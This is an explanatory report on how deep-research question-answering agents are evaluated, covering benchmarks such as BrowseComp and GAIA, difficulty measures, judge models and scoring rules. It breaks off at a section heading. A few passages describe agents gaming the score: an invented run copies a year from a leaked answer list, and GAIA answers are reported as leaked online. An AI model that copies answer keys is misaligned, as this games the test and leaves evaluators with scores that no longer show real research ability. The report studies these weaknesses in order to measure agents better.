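# Evaluating deep-research question-answering agents: answer scoring, tool-use traces and outcome rewards

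## What is a deep-research agent, and what is there to score?

A deep-research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web, reading pages and reasoning about what it finds, often over dozens of steps. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such agents as products, and academic groups build open ones. To compare them, researchers mostly use sets of hard questions, each with a *reference answer* that the test's makers consider correct. The agent returns a name, a date or a number, and a marker checks whether it matches the reference answer. The share of matches is the agent's score, and developers often train agents on the same signal.

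The score covers only the final answer, which may come at the end of a very long record. An agent gets the same score whether it reached the right answer through careful research, from memory, by luck or by coming across the answer key. Evaluators therefore need to know how much a correct answer proves about the research behind it, and what they can learn from the rest of the record.

### The agent loop

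An ordinary search engine returns a ranked list of documents and leaves the reading to the user. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a language model, which writes an answer from the text the system fetches. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard version fetches once and writes once. If the fetched text is irrelevant, the system can't search again. An agent can, because the model decides when to search, what to search for and when it has enough. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the field as converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

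Many of these agents follow a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced, in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context (the text the model works from) and so influences the next step. An action calls a tool, and the tool's output, called the *observation*, is also added to the context. Yao and colleagues deliberately gave their model a weak interface to Wikipedia, so that it would have to use reasoning to find the right page. The model could only fetch the first five sentences of an article, jump to the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer.

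Current agents mainly use two tools, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes. A search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a URL and a snippet of text. A page-visit tool takes a URL and returns the content of that page. The agent's only other action is to stop and answer, though some set-ups add a PDF reader or a Python interpreter.

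Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write such a run as a sequence. At step t the model looks at the question and everything that has happened so far, and produces some reasoning text τₜ and an action aₜ. The tool returns an observation oₜ. A run of n steps is then

ξ = (τ₁, a₁, o₁, τ₂, a₂, o₂, …, τₙ, aₙ)

A completed run has no oₙ because its last action is the answer. The sequence ξ is the *trajectory*. The *tool-use trace* is the trajectory without the reasoning text and the final answer, which leaves the searches, the page visits and the text they returned.

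Some runs never reach an answer. Liu and Zhu stopped their agents after 128 turns or 150 minutes, and a run can also fail because the accumulated text exceeds the model's context. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model from Alibaba, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it ran out of context, and each of those runs counts as a failure. The six agents in the comparison made a median of 14 to 33 searches per question but only one to three page visits. An agent could still read a good deal without opening a page, because every search returned five snippets of up to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) each.

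### Short answers and long reports

The name "deep research" covers two different jobs. One is writing a report, as when someone asks a commercial product to compare electric cars and gets several pages with citations. The other is finding a specific fact, such as the title of a short-lived television series that starred a certain combination of actors. Yu and colleagues use "deep research" only for report writing and call the search for a specific fact "deep search", while Liu and Zhu list OpenAI's Deep Research among the deep search agents. This report uses "deep-research agent" for both, but from here on it covers only questions with one short, checkable answer.

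Short questions and reports need different scoring. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) notes that reports, unlike short questions with their explicit correctness signal, have no reference answer to match. Most evaluators instead have a second language model rate a report for factuality, structure and readability. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) still considers reliable evaluation of such reports an open problem. Some tests fall between short questions and reports. In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) have agents fill in an eight-by-eight table of figures, for example about carmakers, and grade each cell against its own reference answer, with partial credit.

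Short questions can be marked cleanly, but they give an agent little practice in broad exploration. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), which describes the training of a general-purpose agent, observes that an agent can solve most questions in open search datasets by finding one or a few key facts. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent writes good reports. These questions are still the best place to study the gap between an answer and the research behind it, because vague grading is comparatively unlikely to explain the gap.

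### From multi-hop questions to commercial products

Questions that require several documents existed before deep-research agents. For *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers wrote about 113,000 questions on pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. To answer one of them, the reader must name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the album "Apple". One paragraph identifies the singer Andrew Wood, and the other names his earlier band, Malfunkshun. Researchers call such questions *multi-hop* because the reader has to go from one document to the next.

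The crowd workers also marked the sentences that justified each answer, so Yang and colleagues could score answer and evidence separately. They gave their baseline model ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant. It matched the reference answer exactly on 45.5% of the test questions, but it got both the answer and the exact set of supporting sentences on only 12.0%, or about one in four of its exact answers. The combined measure is strict, since one missing or extra sentence counts as a failure. Human workers scored against other workers on a sample of 1,000 questions reached only 52.3% on it, but the model's shortfall is still much larger than strictness alone would explain.

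Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, object that question sets of this type supply a fixed collection of passages, so a system never has to write a query, revise it or notice that something is missing. This objection is slightly overstated for HotpotQA, which has a second setting that draws on the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, but the baseline model in that setting still used a single round of retrieval.

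In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) introduced live web search by training OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser connected to the Bing search engine. The model could issue a search, follow a link, scroll, find a string on the page, or quote a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer from the passages it had quoted. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the main evaluation, human raters compared two answers and picked the better one. They preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. The quotations let raters check an answer without redoing the research.

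The commercial products followed three years later. Google released Deep Research in its Gemini app in December 2024. Citron's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (2024) describes a system that drafts a research plan for the user to approve, searches, starts new searches based on what it has learned, and ends with a report. OpenAI released its version in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), a run takes 5 to 30 minutes, and the model was trained with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. The model tried whole tasks and OpenAI adjusted it according to a reward, but OpenAI did not specify in the announcement how it computed the reward. *SurveyWeave* (2026) dates Perplexity's product to 2025. Xie and colleagues report that by 2026 practitioners were also using command-line coding agents such as Claude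 Code and Codex for open-web research.

As the products developed, the tests became harder, moving from questions about single facts to questions whose answers an agent must piece together from many pages. The best known of these harder tests is OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

### Four runs at one question

An invented example shows what the marks capture. An agent must find the year a small museum opened, given that the museum stands in a former salt warehouse, owes its existence to a retired ferry captain, and once lent a ship's bell to a national exhibition. The reference answer is 1974. Four runs go as follows.

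| Run | What the agent does | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches on the clues, finds a candidate museum, opens pages that confirm all three clues, and reads off the opening year | 1974 | Right |
| B | Names the museum and the year from memory, runs one search that confirms the warehouse, and stops | 1974 | Right |
| C | Finds the museum's own history page, but mistakes the year in which a local society formed for the year in which the museum opened | 1971 | Wrong |
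| D | Searches for the wording of the question, lands on a leaked list of the test's answers, and copies the year | 1974 | Right |

The last column shows the *outcome label*, which is 1 if the final answer aₙ matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Two trajectories that end in the same answer therefore get the same label, whatever steps came before. Marking the answers more carefully would not separate run A from run D, because the runs differ in how they reached their answers. Accuracy, the average of the four labels, is 75%, although only one run did the research that the question was meant to require. A developer who uses the label as a training reward also gives A, B and D the same reward.

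*Process quality* is how well the steps of a run find, check and use evidence, whatever the final answer. It is a property of the whole trajectory. Run A has it, run D doesn't, and runs B and C are harder to judge. Run B arguably worked sensibly if the aim is only to get the year, as would a person who already knew the museum and looked up one detail. But it left two clues unchecked, and confirming that the museum is in a salt warehouse doesn't confirm when it opened. Run C searched well but failed at reading. It ranks above B at finding pages, yet it gets the same label as a run that found nothing. Yu and colleagues point out that a correct response may not come from valid reasoning, and that a wrong one is little help in finding the cause of the error.

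Cases like Run D also occur in real evaluations. In a footnote to its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that the answers to GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, had leaked widely online, so it had blocked several websites during the evaluation.

Yao and colleagues made an early count of right answers that rested on faulty research. They read 50 randomly chosen correct runs of their ReAct agent on HotpotQA and found invented facts or reasoning in three of them (6%). Among 50 correct answers from the same model without tools, the figure was 14%. The samples are tiny and the runs were limited to seven steps, so we can't infer much from either figure about an agent that makes thirty searches. Longer runs leave more room for an error described in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), in which a weakly supported claim enters the record and the agent keeps reusing it as evidence.

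Yu and colleagues studied more recent agents by having GPT-5 read full trajectories from two models on four tests and list the errors in how each agent searched and used evidence. In seven of the eight model-test combinations, the share of runs without such an error was within five percentage points of the share of correct answers. The exception was GPT-5-mini on XBench-DS, a set of multi-step search questions. It answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, but only 19 runs were free of errors, mainly because GPT-5 judged that the agent had stopped too early. So at least 22 runs reached a correct answer but contained an error, much like run B.

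The close match in the other seven cases is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues take it as support for their list of errors, reasoning that agents that work well tend to answer well. That is plausible, but GPT-5 may also have been more likely to report errors in a run that ended in a wrong answer, and these totals can't rule that out.

The outcome label is still a reasonable choice. It is easy to apply, and people can usually agree on it. They agree less about evidence. HotpotQA workers, for example, agreed less about which sentences supported an answer than about the answer itself. An evaluator who prescribes the steps also risks penalizing a good route that nobody had thought of. But the score is less reliable for predicting how an agent will do on a question whose answer is not on file anywhere. For such a question, run D's method is worthless, and run B's is only as good as the model's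 memory. Run C would still give its user the wrong year, but if it cites the history page, the user can open it and find the mistake in a minute.

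## How are questions made hard to answer but easy to check?

A correct answer is evidence of research only if the agent had no easier way to get it. Test designers therefore look for questions that can't be answered by a quick search or a good guess, but whose answers are short enough to check in seconds. Most designers start with the answer and work backwards to the question.

### Working backwards from a fact

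Take an invented case. The designer starts from a fact, here the existence of a shipyard called Harsund. The answer has to be short and has to stay the same from year to year, which rules out asking who runs the yard now. The designer then reads about Harsund and collects facts that tie it to other things. The yard once repaired a ferry, the *Solveig*, and an engineer called Brandt served an apprenticeship there. Neither name goes into the question. In their place the designer puts descriptions that lead a step further away: the *Solveig*'s cook later founded a hill town's brass band, and a flood destroyed a bridge that Brandt had designed. The finished question is:

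*Which shipyard repaired a ferry whose cook later founded a hill town's brass band, and trained an apprentice whose bridge a flood later destroyed?*

Several yards meet each of the question's two conditions, but only Harsund meets both. Anyone given the name can confirm it by looking up the yard's repairs and apprentices. Finding the name is harder because it requires finding one brass band among thousands, and no directory sorts bands by the founder's previous job.

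Finally, the designer checks that a quick search doesn't find the answer. OpenAI followed this process for BrowseComp, which it released in April 2025. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, human trainers wrote all 1,266 questions. For each question, they ran five Google searches and confirmed that no first page of results contained the answer. They also checked that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), OpenAI o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research model couldn't solve the question, and they aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes.

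These checks are sensible but limited, since a sixth search might find the answer after five failed. The model check also makes the early scores harder to interpret. The trainers kept questions partly because a model had failed them, so that model was bound to do badly on them.

It is easy to check that Harsund fits the clues, but much harder to check that no other yard does. If another yard fits, an agent can do flawless research and still score zero. The paper introducing a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp measured how often this happens.

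### BrowseComp-ZH and GAIA

In *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) applied the backwards method to the Chinese web. They wrote new questions because translated ones often reduce to keyword matching, and because English questions may rely on sites such as Wikipedia or IMDb, which have no close Chinese equivalents. Ten annotators with master's degrees or doctorates tested each draft on Baidu, Bing and Google, using three sets of keywords per engine, and revised it if the answer appeared on any first page of results. They also revised questions that both GPT-4o and DeepSeek answered easily with web search.

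That left 480 drafts. Annotators then tried one another's questions for ten minutes each, using search engines but no language models, and removed the 76 they solved. For the remaining 404, Zhou and colleagues collected answers from several strong AI systems and had people check whether any answer other than the intended one also met every condition. They found such an answer for 115 questions, more than a quarter, and removed them. The final test has 289 questions, some of which may still have a second answer that none of the systems proposed.

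OpenAI's Deep Research had the best early score on BrowseComp-ZH, at 42.9%. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% without web access but only 7.6% with web search. Testing a question on search engines doesn't prevent a model from answering it from memory.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), an older test, is difficult because its questions are tedious. Its 466 questions are conceptually simple for people but require a string of accurate steps. In a made-up question of this style, the agent would have to count the seats on an attached floor plan of an old theatre, find the number of seats in the new one on a council website, and give the percentage difference to one decimal place. None of the information is hidden, but an error at any step would make the answer wrong.

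Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools their annotators had needed. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps and one tool, level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. They took from 6 minutes on the simplest questions to 17 minutes on the most complex. By October 2025, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached 64.8% on the 165 public validation questions.

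A GAIA score is weaker evidence of search ability than a BrowseComp score because many GAIA questions also test whether a model can read an image or a spreadsheet. Mialon and colleagues also accept that an assistant may recall a piece of evidence instead of retrieving it.

### From one half to nine tenths

BrowseComp looked very hard when it came out. OpenAI reported scores of 0.6% for GPT-4o, 1.9% for GPT-4o with browsing and 9.9% for o1. Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, reproduces these figures in *BrowseComp*. OpenAI's deep research agent solved around half of the questions. Scores have since passed 90%. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and on two trackers of developers' published scores, Steel.dev and LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*.

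| Reported | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | Inspect Evals |
| April 2025 | OpenAI deep research | about half | InfoQ |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| February 2026, later revised | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents in parallel | 92.2% | Steel.dev |
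| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | Steel.dev |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | LLM Reference |
| November 2026 | LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% | LLM Reference |

The last figure comes from the model card that Meituan, LongCat's developer, published on November 9. The highest figure Steel.dev mentions is 93.3%, for a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Small models have also caught up with the 2025 agent. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *FORT-Searcher* that Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, scored 53.2% before and 74.4% after they trained it on search runs by a stronger model.

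Scores at the top of the table no longer separate systems well. With 1,266 questions and a score near 92%, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points in either direction. The set-ups also differ, since Meituan allowed LongCat-2.5 up to 1,024 rounds of exploration while Moonshot stopped Kimi K3.1 Pro at 500 steps. How a program shortens a long history can matter more than the choice of model. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% when the program discards the old history and at 69.0% when it condenses the history instead.

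Some of the rise may also come from memory or leaked answers, since the questions have been available for more than a year and a half. OpenAI distributes them encrypted, but anyone running the test has to decrypt them.

### A fixed collection of documents

Two agents that take BrowseComp on the live web may use different search engines, and the web changes between runs. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a higher-scoring agent reasoned better or had a better search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removed this problem by giving every agent the same 100,195 documents to search.

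BrowseComp consists only of questions and answers, so the first step was to find the pages that supported each answer. OpenAI's o3 model was given each question with its answer and told to find a web page for each clue. It failed on 124 of the 1,266 questions, and for another 137, at least one cited page couldn't be downloaded. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours on the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that justified each clue, and where something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

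The students labelled *evidence documents*, which support part of the solution, and *gold documents*, which contain the final answer, though not necessarily as a matching string. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has written, that person's publication list is a gold document even if it doesn't state the number. Questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 2.9 gold documents.

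A collection of only useful pages would be too easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added *hard negatives*, pages that look relevant but don't support the answer. For the shipyard question, these might be pages about other brass bands and other lost bridges. To find hard negatives, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then used a Google search service to get up to 100 results per query. After removing duplicates, they had about 76 negatives per question.

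Fixing the set of documents made it possible to change only the *retriever*, the program that ranks documents for a query. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with BM25, a long-established method that scores documents by the words they share with the query, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that compares texts by meaning. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it also made slightly fewer searches (21.7 per question, down from 23.2) and found 79% of the evidence documents, up from 62%. So a 14-point gap between two agents on the live web could, in principle, come entirely from their search engines.

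Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. This directly supports the idea behind the backwards method, since nearly all of the difficulty lay in finding the pages rather than reading them.

The fixed collection has its own drawbacks. The 830 surviving questions are those for which o3 or the students could assemble the evidence, so they may be easier than the 436 that were dropped. In the main experiments, the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contained the answer in those tokens. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6% with the neural retriever. To test whether 100,000 documents were too few, Chen and colleagues added millions more. The ranking of retrievers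 stayed the same, but the test used only two weak agents, neither of which scored above 11%.

Difficulty depends on the search tool as well as the question, so a question that couldn't be answered with the search engines of 2025 may be answerable with a better one. When Chen and colleagues used the entire question as a single query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents on average, and the neural retriever's top five contained 14.5%.

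### The cheapest route to an answer

Deng and colleagues argue that a question's difficulty depends on the easiest way an agent could establish the answer, whether or not the designer intended it. Designers often judge difficulty instead by how they built the question, counting its clues and the links between them.

Their definition starts with a set of clues P, where Ans(P) is the set of all candidates that satisfy every clue in P. P is *identifying* if Ans(P) contains only the reference answer. The full set of clues must be identifying for the question to have a unique answer, but a smaller set may be identifying too. In that case, an agent can ignore the other clues.

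They then imagine a solver that follows three rules. It may use a name in a query only if the name stands in the question or in something it has already retrieved. It has no memory of facts about this particular question. And it doesn't guess, so it answers only when the retrieved text confirms an identifying set of clues. For such a solver,

D ≥ Q* ≥ min over identifying P of max{ M(P), dep(P) }

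D is the lowest average number of retrieval calls that any rule-following solver can achieve on its successful runs, and Q* is the number of calls on the route that needs the fewest. M(P) is the fewest calls that could collect the evidence for P if the solver could issue any query, including queries with names it hasn't found yet. Each route has a longest chain of searches in which every search needs a name from the one before, and dep(P) is the length of that chain on the route where it is shortest.

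The solver can't stop until it has confirmed an identifying set, so every successful run is a route and takes at least Q* calls. Every route must collect the evidence, which takes at least M(P) calls, and must also be at least as long as any chain it contains.

Here is the intended route for the shipyard question, assuming that each fact is on its own page and that no search returns two of those pages.

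| Search | Starts from | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The band and the cook, as the question describes them | The founder's name, Olsen |
| 2 | Olsen | The ferry, the *Solveig* |
| 3 | *Solveig* | The four yards that repaired it, Harsund among them |
| 4 | The bridge and the flood, as the question describes them | The designer's name, Brandt |
| 5 | Brandt | The apprenticeship at Harsund |

Four yards fit the ferry clue and several fit the bridge clue, so it takes both clues to identify the yard. Confirming both takes five pages, so M = 5. Searches 4 and 5 don't depend on the ferry, so the longest chain of dependent searches runs from search 1 to search 3, which gives dep = 3. The bound is max{5, 3} = 5.

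Now suppose the designer makes the question richer by adding a third clue, that the yard's gate carried a weathervane shaped like a sturgeon. Only one yard ever had such a weathervane, and one web page describes it. This clue identifies the yard on its own, and a single search using the question's own words confirms it. For the set containing only this clue, M = 1 and dep = 1, so the bound falls from five to one. The question is longer and looks harder, but an agent can skip the band, the cook, the ferry and the bridge.

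Deng and colleagues call this risk *single-clue selectivity* and name three others. In *evidence co-coverage*, one page supports several clues. If a local historian's article told the cook's whole story and listed the yards that repaired the *Solveig*, one search would replace the first three, and the bound would be three. *Exposed constants* are names, numbers or phrases in the question that an agent can search for directly. If the question named the *Solveig* instead of describing its cook, the agent could start at search 3, and the bound would again be three. *Prior-knowledge binding* happens when a model connects the clues to the answer from memory. The bound stays at five because it applies to a solver without such memory, but the model may need only one search or none.

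The no-guessing rule also matters in practice, because an agent could run only searches 4 and 5, see Harsund and answer at once. It would be right without having ruled out the other yards that trained an engineer with an unlucky bridge, and it would get the same mark as an agent that ran all five searches.

The bound describes a disciplined solver. Real agents can fall below it, or far above it if they miss a short route. Nobody can calculate the bound on the open web, because that would require listing every candidate that fits each clue.

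### Measuring difficulty from the trace

Deng and colleagues can't compute which route to the answer takes the least work, so they run an agent on each question and measure three things in the runs that succeed.

- *Solving cost* is the number of retrieval calls in the run.
- *Answer hit time* is the first round in which the reference answer appears, either in retrieved text or in the model's own visible text. Anything before the first retrieval counts as round 0.
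- *Answer-before-evidence* is 1 if the model names the reference answer before any retrieved text contains it, and 0 otherwise.

In the museum example, run B named the right year from memory, so it has a hit time of 0 and an answer-before-evidence value of 1. However, a hit means only that the right answer has appeared. On the shipyard question, an agent that makes one search per round has a hit time of 3 because Harsund first appears then, in a list with three other yards, even though the agent has no reason yet to prefer it.

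The measures of difficulty can disagree sharply. Deng and colleagues sampled 200 questions from OpenSeeker, an open dataset for training search agents, and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Successful runs averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, but the answer first appeared at round 2.5 on average, and in 20% of the runs the model named the answer before finding it. A round can include several calls, so the two averages are in different units. Still, much of the searching must have come after the answer had appeared, either to confirm it or as a detour.

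The figures also depend on who is searching. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B, the same OpenSeeker questions took more calls and the answer appeared later:

| Dataset | Answer hit time | Solving cost | Answer before evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% | 49.5% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% | 59.5% |
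| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |

Deng and colleagues built the FORT dataset to resist shortcuts. DeepResearch-9K is unusual because the model failed half of its questions, but when it succeeded, the answer had usually appeared within a few rounds. Accuracy alone would put this dataset among the hardest in the table.

To check whether the third measure detects what it is meant to, three annotators with graduate research training read 200 trajectories, half with a value of 1 and half with a value of 0, without knowing which was which. They confirmed that the model had proposed the answer before finding support for it in 89% of the first group and 3% of the second. That is good agreement, but the 3% matters more than it seems to, because runs with a value of 0 are far more common. If the measure flags 10 runs in 100, about 9 of them are real cases, and it misses nearly 3 more among the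 other 90, so it catches roughly three-quarters of the real cases. It also can't distinguish a remembered answer from a lucky guess.

To test whether the four risks drive difficulty, Deng and colleagues removed their safeguards one after another on sets of 3,000 questions. The safeguards include choosing obscure subjects, drawing facts from different sources, and replacing exact values with vaguer ones, such as a decade for a year. With all the safeguards in place, the agent solved 64.2% of the questions, and on average it made 92.3 calls per question and the answer appeared at round 16.1. With all six removed, it solved 92.0% with 30.7 calls per question, and the answer appeared at round 4.5. When they removed only one safeguard at a time, removing the vaguer values made the answer appear earliest, at round 9.3.

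Vague clues, however, can fit more than one answer, the same problem that eliminated more than a quarter of BrowseComp-ZH's candidate questions. Deng and colleagues audited 50 questions that their test agent had at first failed to solve and that they later repaired. Only 72% of the original versions had a unique answer, so the agent's failure was not a reliable sign of difficulty. Narrowing the vaguest clues raised the share to 90%. Even among the questions that had needed no repair, 6% had a second valid answer, and an agent that found it would have been marked wrong.

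## How is a final answer marked, and how reliable is the mark?

An agent can lose a mark it deserves because it gives a second valid answer, the marker misreads a correct answer, or the reference answer is wrong. Such errors are rare on a well-made test, but the leading agents now miss only about eight in a hundred BrowseComp questions, so two or three wrong marks per hundred are enough to distort a comparison between them.

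### From a paragraph to a verdict

Agents usually answer in sentences. For the shipyard question, an agent might write a paragraph about the brass band and the ferry and conclude that the yard was "most likely Harsund Skipsverft". The reference answer is just "Harsund".

The simplest marker is a program that checks whether two strings are the same. HotpotQA's scores came from this kind of comparison. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it would reject "Harsund Skipsverft". GAIA's original scoring uses slightly looser string matching. *DAGent* (2026), which proposes a planning method for deep-research agents, replaced it with a judge model to keep the marking consistent across tests.

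A judge model receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer. It doesn't research the question, so its job is much easier than the agent's. Under the BrowseComp-Plus prompt that *DAGent* reproduces, it works in three steps:

1. It copies out the exact final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one.
2. It compares the extracted answer with the reference answer, allowing a small margin of error for numbers.
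3. It gives a yes or a no. It should say no only if the answer is factually incorrect, contradicts the reference answer, or lacks essential identifying information.

Small differences in the wording of the grading instructions can change the verdict. *ContextBudget* (2026), which studies how search agents manage a limited context, allows an answer to include more detail than the reference as long as the extra detail is correct, but the judge model can't look that detail up. If an agent answers "Harsund, in Denmark" and the yard is in Norway, the verdict depends on whether the judge model learned the yard's location in training.

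Evaluators also choose different judges. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for BrowseComp-Plus, *ContextBudget* used Qwen3-32B, and *DAGent* used GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4.1 for borderline cases. In the Inspect Evals version of BrowseComp, the model under test judges its own answers by default, so a comparison of two models under that setting also uses two different judges.

### Runs that end without an answer

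Unfinished runs and wrong answers both count as failures, but users usually can't spot a wrong answer the way they can a missing one.

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the makers of BrowseComp-Plus) reports enough figures to separate the two. The *Bathys* team trained a 27-billion-parameter search agent in three stages and ran each version on the same 200 BrowseComp questions. The last two columns below follow from the team's figures if no unfinished run counted as correct.

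| Version | Runs finished | Correct, all questions | Correct, finished runs | Wrong answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating stronger models | 84.5% | 65.0% | 76.9% | 19.5% |
| After learning from runs labelled good or bad | 73.5% | 66.5% | 90.5% | 7.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 94.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% | 18.5% |

The third version has the highest accuracy, nine points above the second, but it also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. When the second version did answer, it was right nine times out of ten. This doesn't prove that it was the more careful agent, because the runs it finished may have been on easier questions.

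A wrong answer scores no worse than no answer, so an agent that is running out of time should guess. Some evaluators force it to. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026), which studies when to cut an unproductive search short, uses a prompt that tells the agent to stop calling tools and give the answer it considers most likely. Agents respond differently to being forced to answer, so the prompt may help some more than others.

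Xie and colleagues use a different rule for table cells where no authoritative source discloses the figure. A precise number scores 0, and an explicit "not available" with a justification scores 1. Cells still empty after 200 tool calls or 30 minutes also score 0, so a blank doesn't count as "not available".

### Stated confidence

BrowseComp's prompt also asks the agent how confident it is, as a percentage. Evaluators use this to compute a *calibration error*, which measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. One common version sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

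calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total number of answers. For example, suppose an agent gives ten answers. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets three right (60%), a gap of 30 points. It states 50% confidence on the other five and gets two right (40%), a gap of 10 points. Each group contains half of the answers, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 20 points.

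A low calibration error doesn't make the stated confidence useful. The agent in the example got five out of ten right. If it had stated 50% every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence wouldn't have helped anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

On BrowseComp-Plus with the neural retriever, Chen and colleagues measured a calibration error of 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1. A single model's calibration error can also change with the search index. In *Self-Evolving Search Index*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the documents and the BM25 retriever, and changed only the text under which the index filed each document. With the new index, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 58.9%, and its calibration error fell from 42% to 26%. This is probably because an overconfident agent's calibration error falls when it gets more answers right, even if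 it's no better at judging its own work.

Calibration errors from different sources may not be comparable either. OpenAI didn't publish the formula it used for BrowseComp, so Inspect Evals used the one above. It got 48% for o1, while OpenAI reported 65%, although the accuracies were almost identical (10% and 9.9%). Inspect Evals ran only the first 100 questions, which could explain part of the gap.

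### Answers with several parts

Many research questions ask for a list. In *DeepSearchQA*, a set of 900 questions from Google, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compare the agent's list S with the reference list G using three measures:

- *Precision* is the share of S that is correct, |S ∩ G| / |S|.
- *Recall* is the share of G that the agent found, |S ∩ G| / |G|.
- *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

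Suppose four museums meet the conditions, and the agent lists five, three of them correct. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 is 0.67. If it had listed twenty museums, including all four correct ones, its recall would have been perfect but its F1 only 0.33. Questions with a single answer need a separate rule. An agent that answers "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup would get an F1 of 0.67, but Gupta and colleagues count the answer as a failure.

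They also put every response into one of four categories. For Google's own Gemini Deep Research agent, 66.1% of responses were fully correct, 10.0% contained nothing correct, 10.3% contained the whole reference list plus at least one wrong item, and the remaining 13.7% or so contained only part of the list. The agent's average F1 was 81.9, nearly 16 points above its fully correct rate, so its performance can look quite different depending on which number is reported.

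*WideSearch* (2025) has agents fill in a table. Its strictest score is the success rate, which requires the entire table to match. It also reports F1 for whole rows and for single cells. *Web2BigTable* (2026), which tested a multi-agent system on WideSearch, explains that the marker compares cells using exact match for categories, a tolerance for numbers, a standard form for links, and a judge model for free text. The judge model is therefore not used on cells that a simple program can check. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) adds an F1 for columns to show whether the agent identified the right entities.

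All-or-nothing scores fall quickly as answers include more items. If an answer has six independent items and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole answer is right only 26% of the time. *VeriWeb* (2025), a set of 302 web research tasks whose answers average 5.7 items, reports both a success rate and a completion rate, which is meant to reflect the share of correct items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research agent had a success rate of 10.3% and a completion rate of 35.3%. The completion rate only estimates the share of correct items, because it comes from a judge model that rates the answer from 0 to 10. The paper names o3 as the judge in its main text and GPT-4.1 in its appendix.

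### How often judges and people disagree

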